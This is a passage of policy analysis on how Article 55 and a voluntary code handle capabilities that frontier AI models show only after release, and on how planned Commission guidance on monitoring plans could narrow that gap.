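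Article 55 requires developers of the strongest models to evaluate those models' capabilities. But the evaluations consist mainly of tests, and the article doesn't require anyone to search records of ordinary use for abilities the tests missed. The code's monitoring after release could include such a search, though the code is optional and its purpose is to track systemic risks. Australia's addendum names unexpected behaviour, but only as an example of what agencies may monitor.

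The Commission could narrow the gap without a new law. Its guidance on monitoring plans, due in September 2027, could suggest that providers list the abilities they first saw after release, with the date, the version and the tools involved. Because the template will be voluntary, a provider could still leave that part blank.
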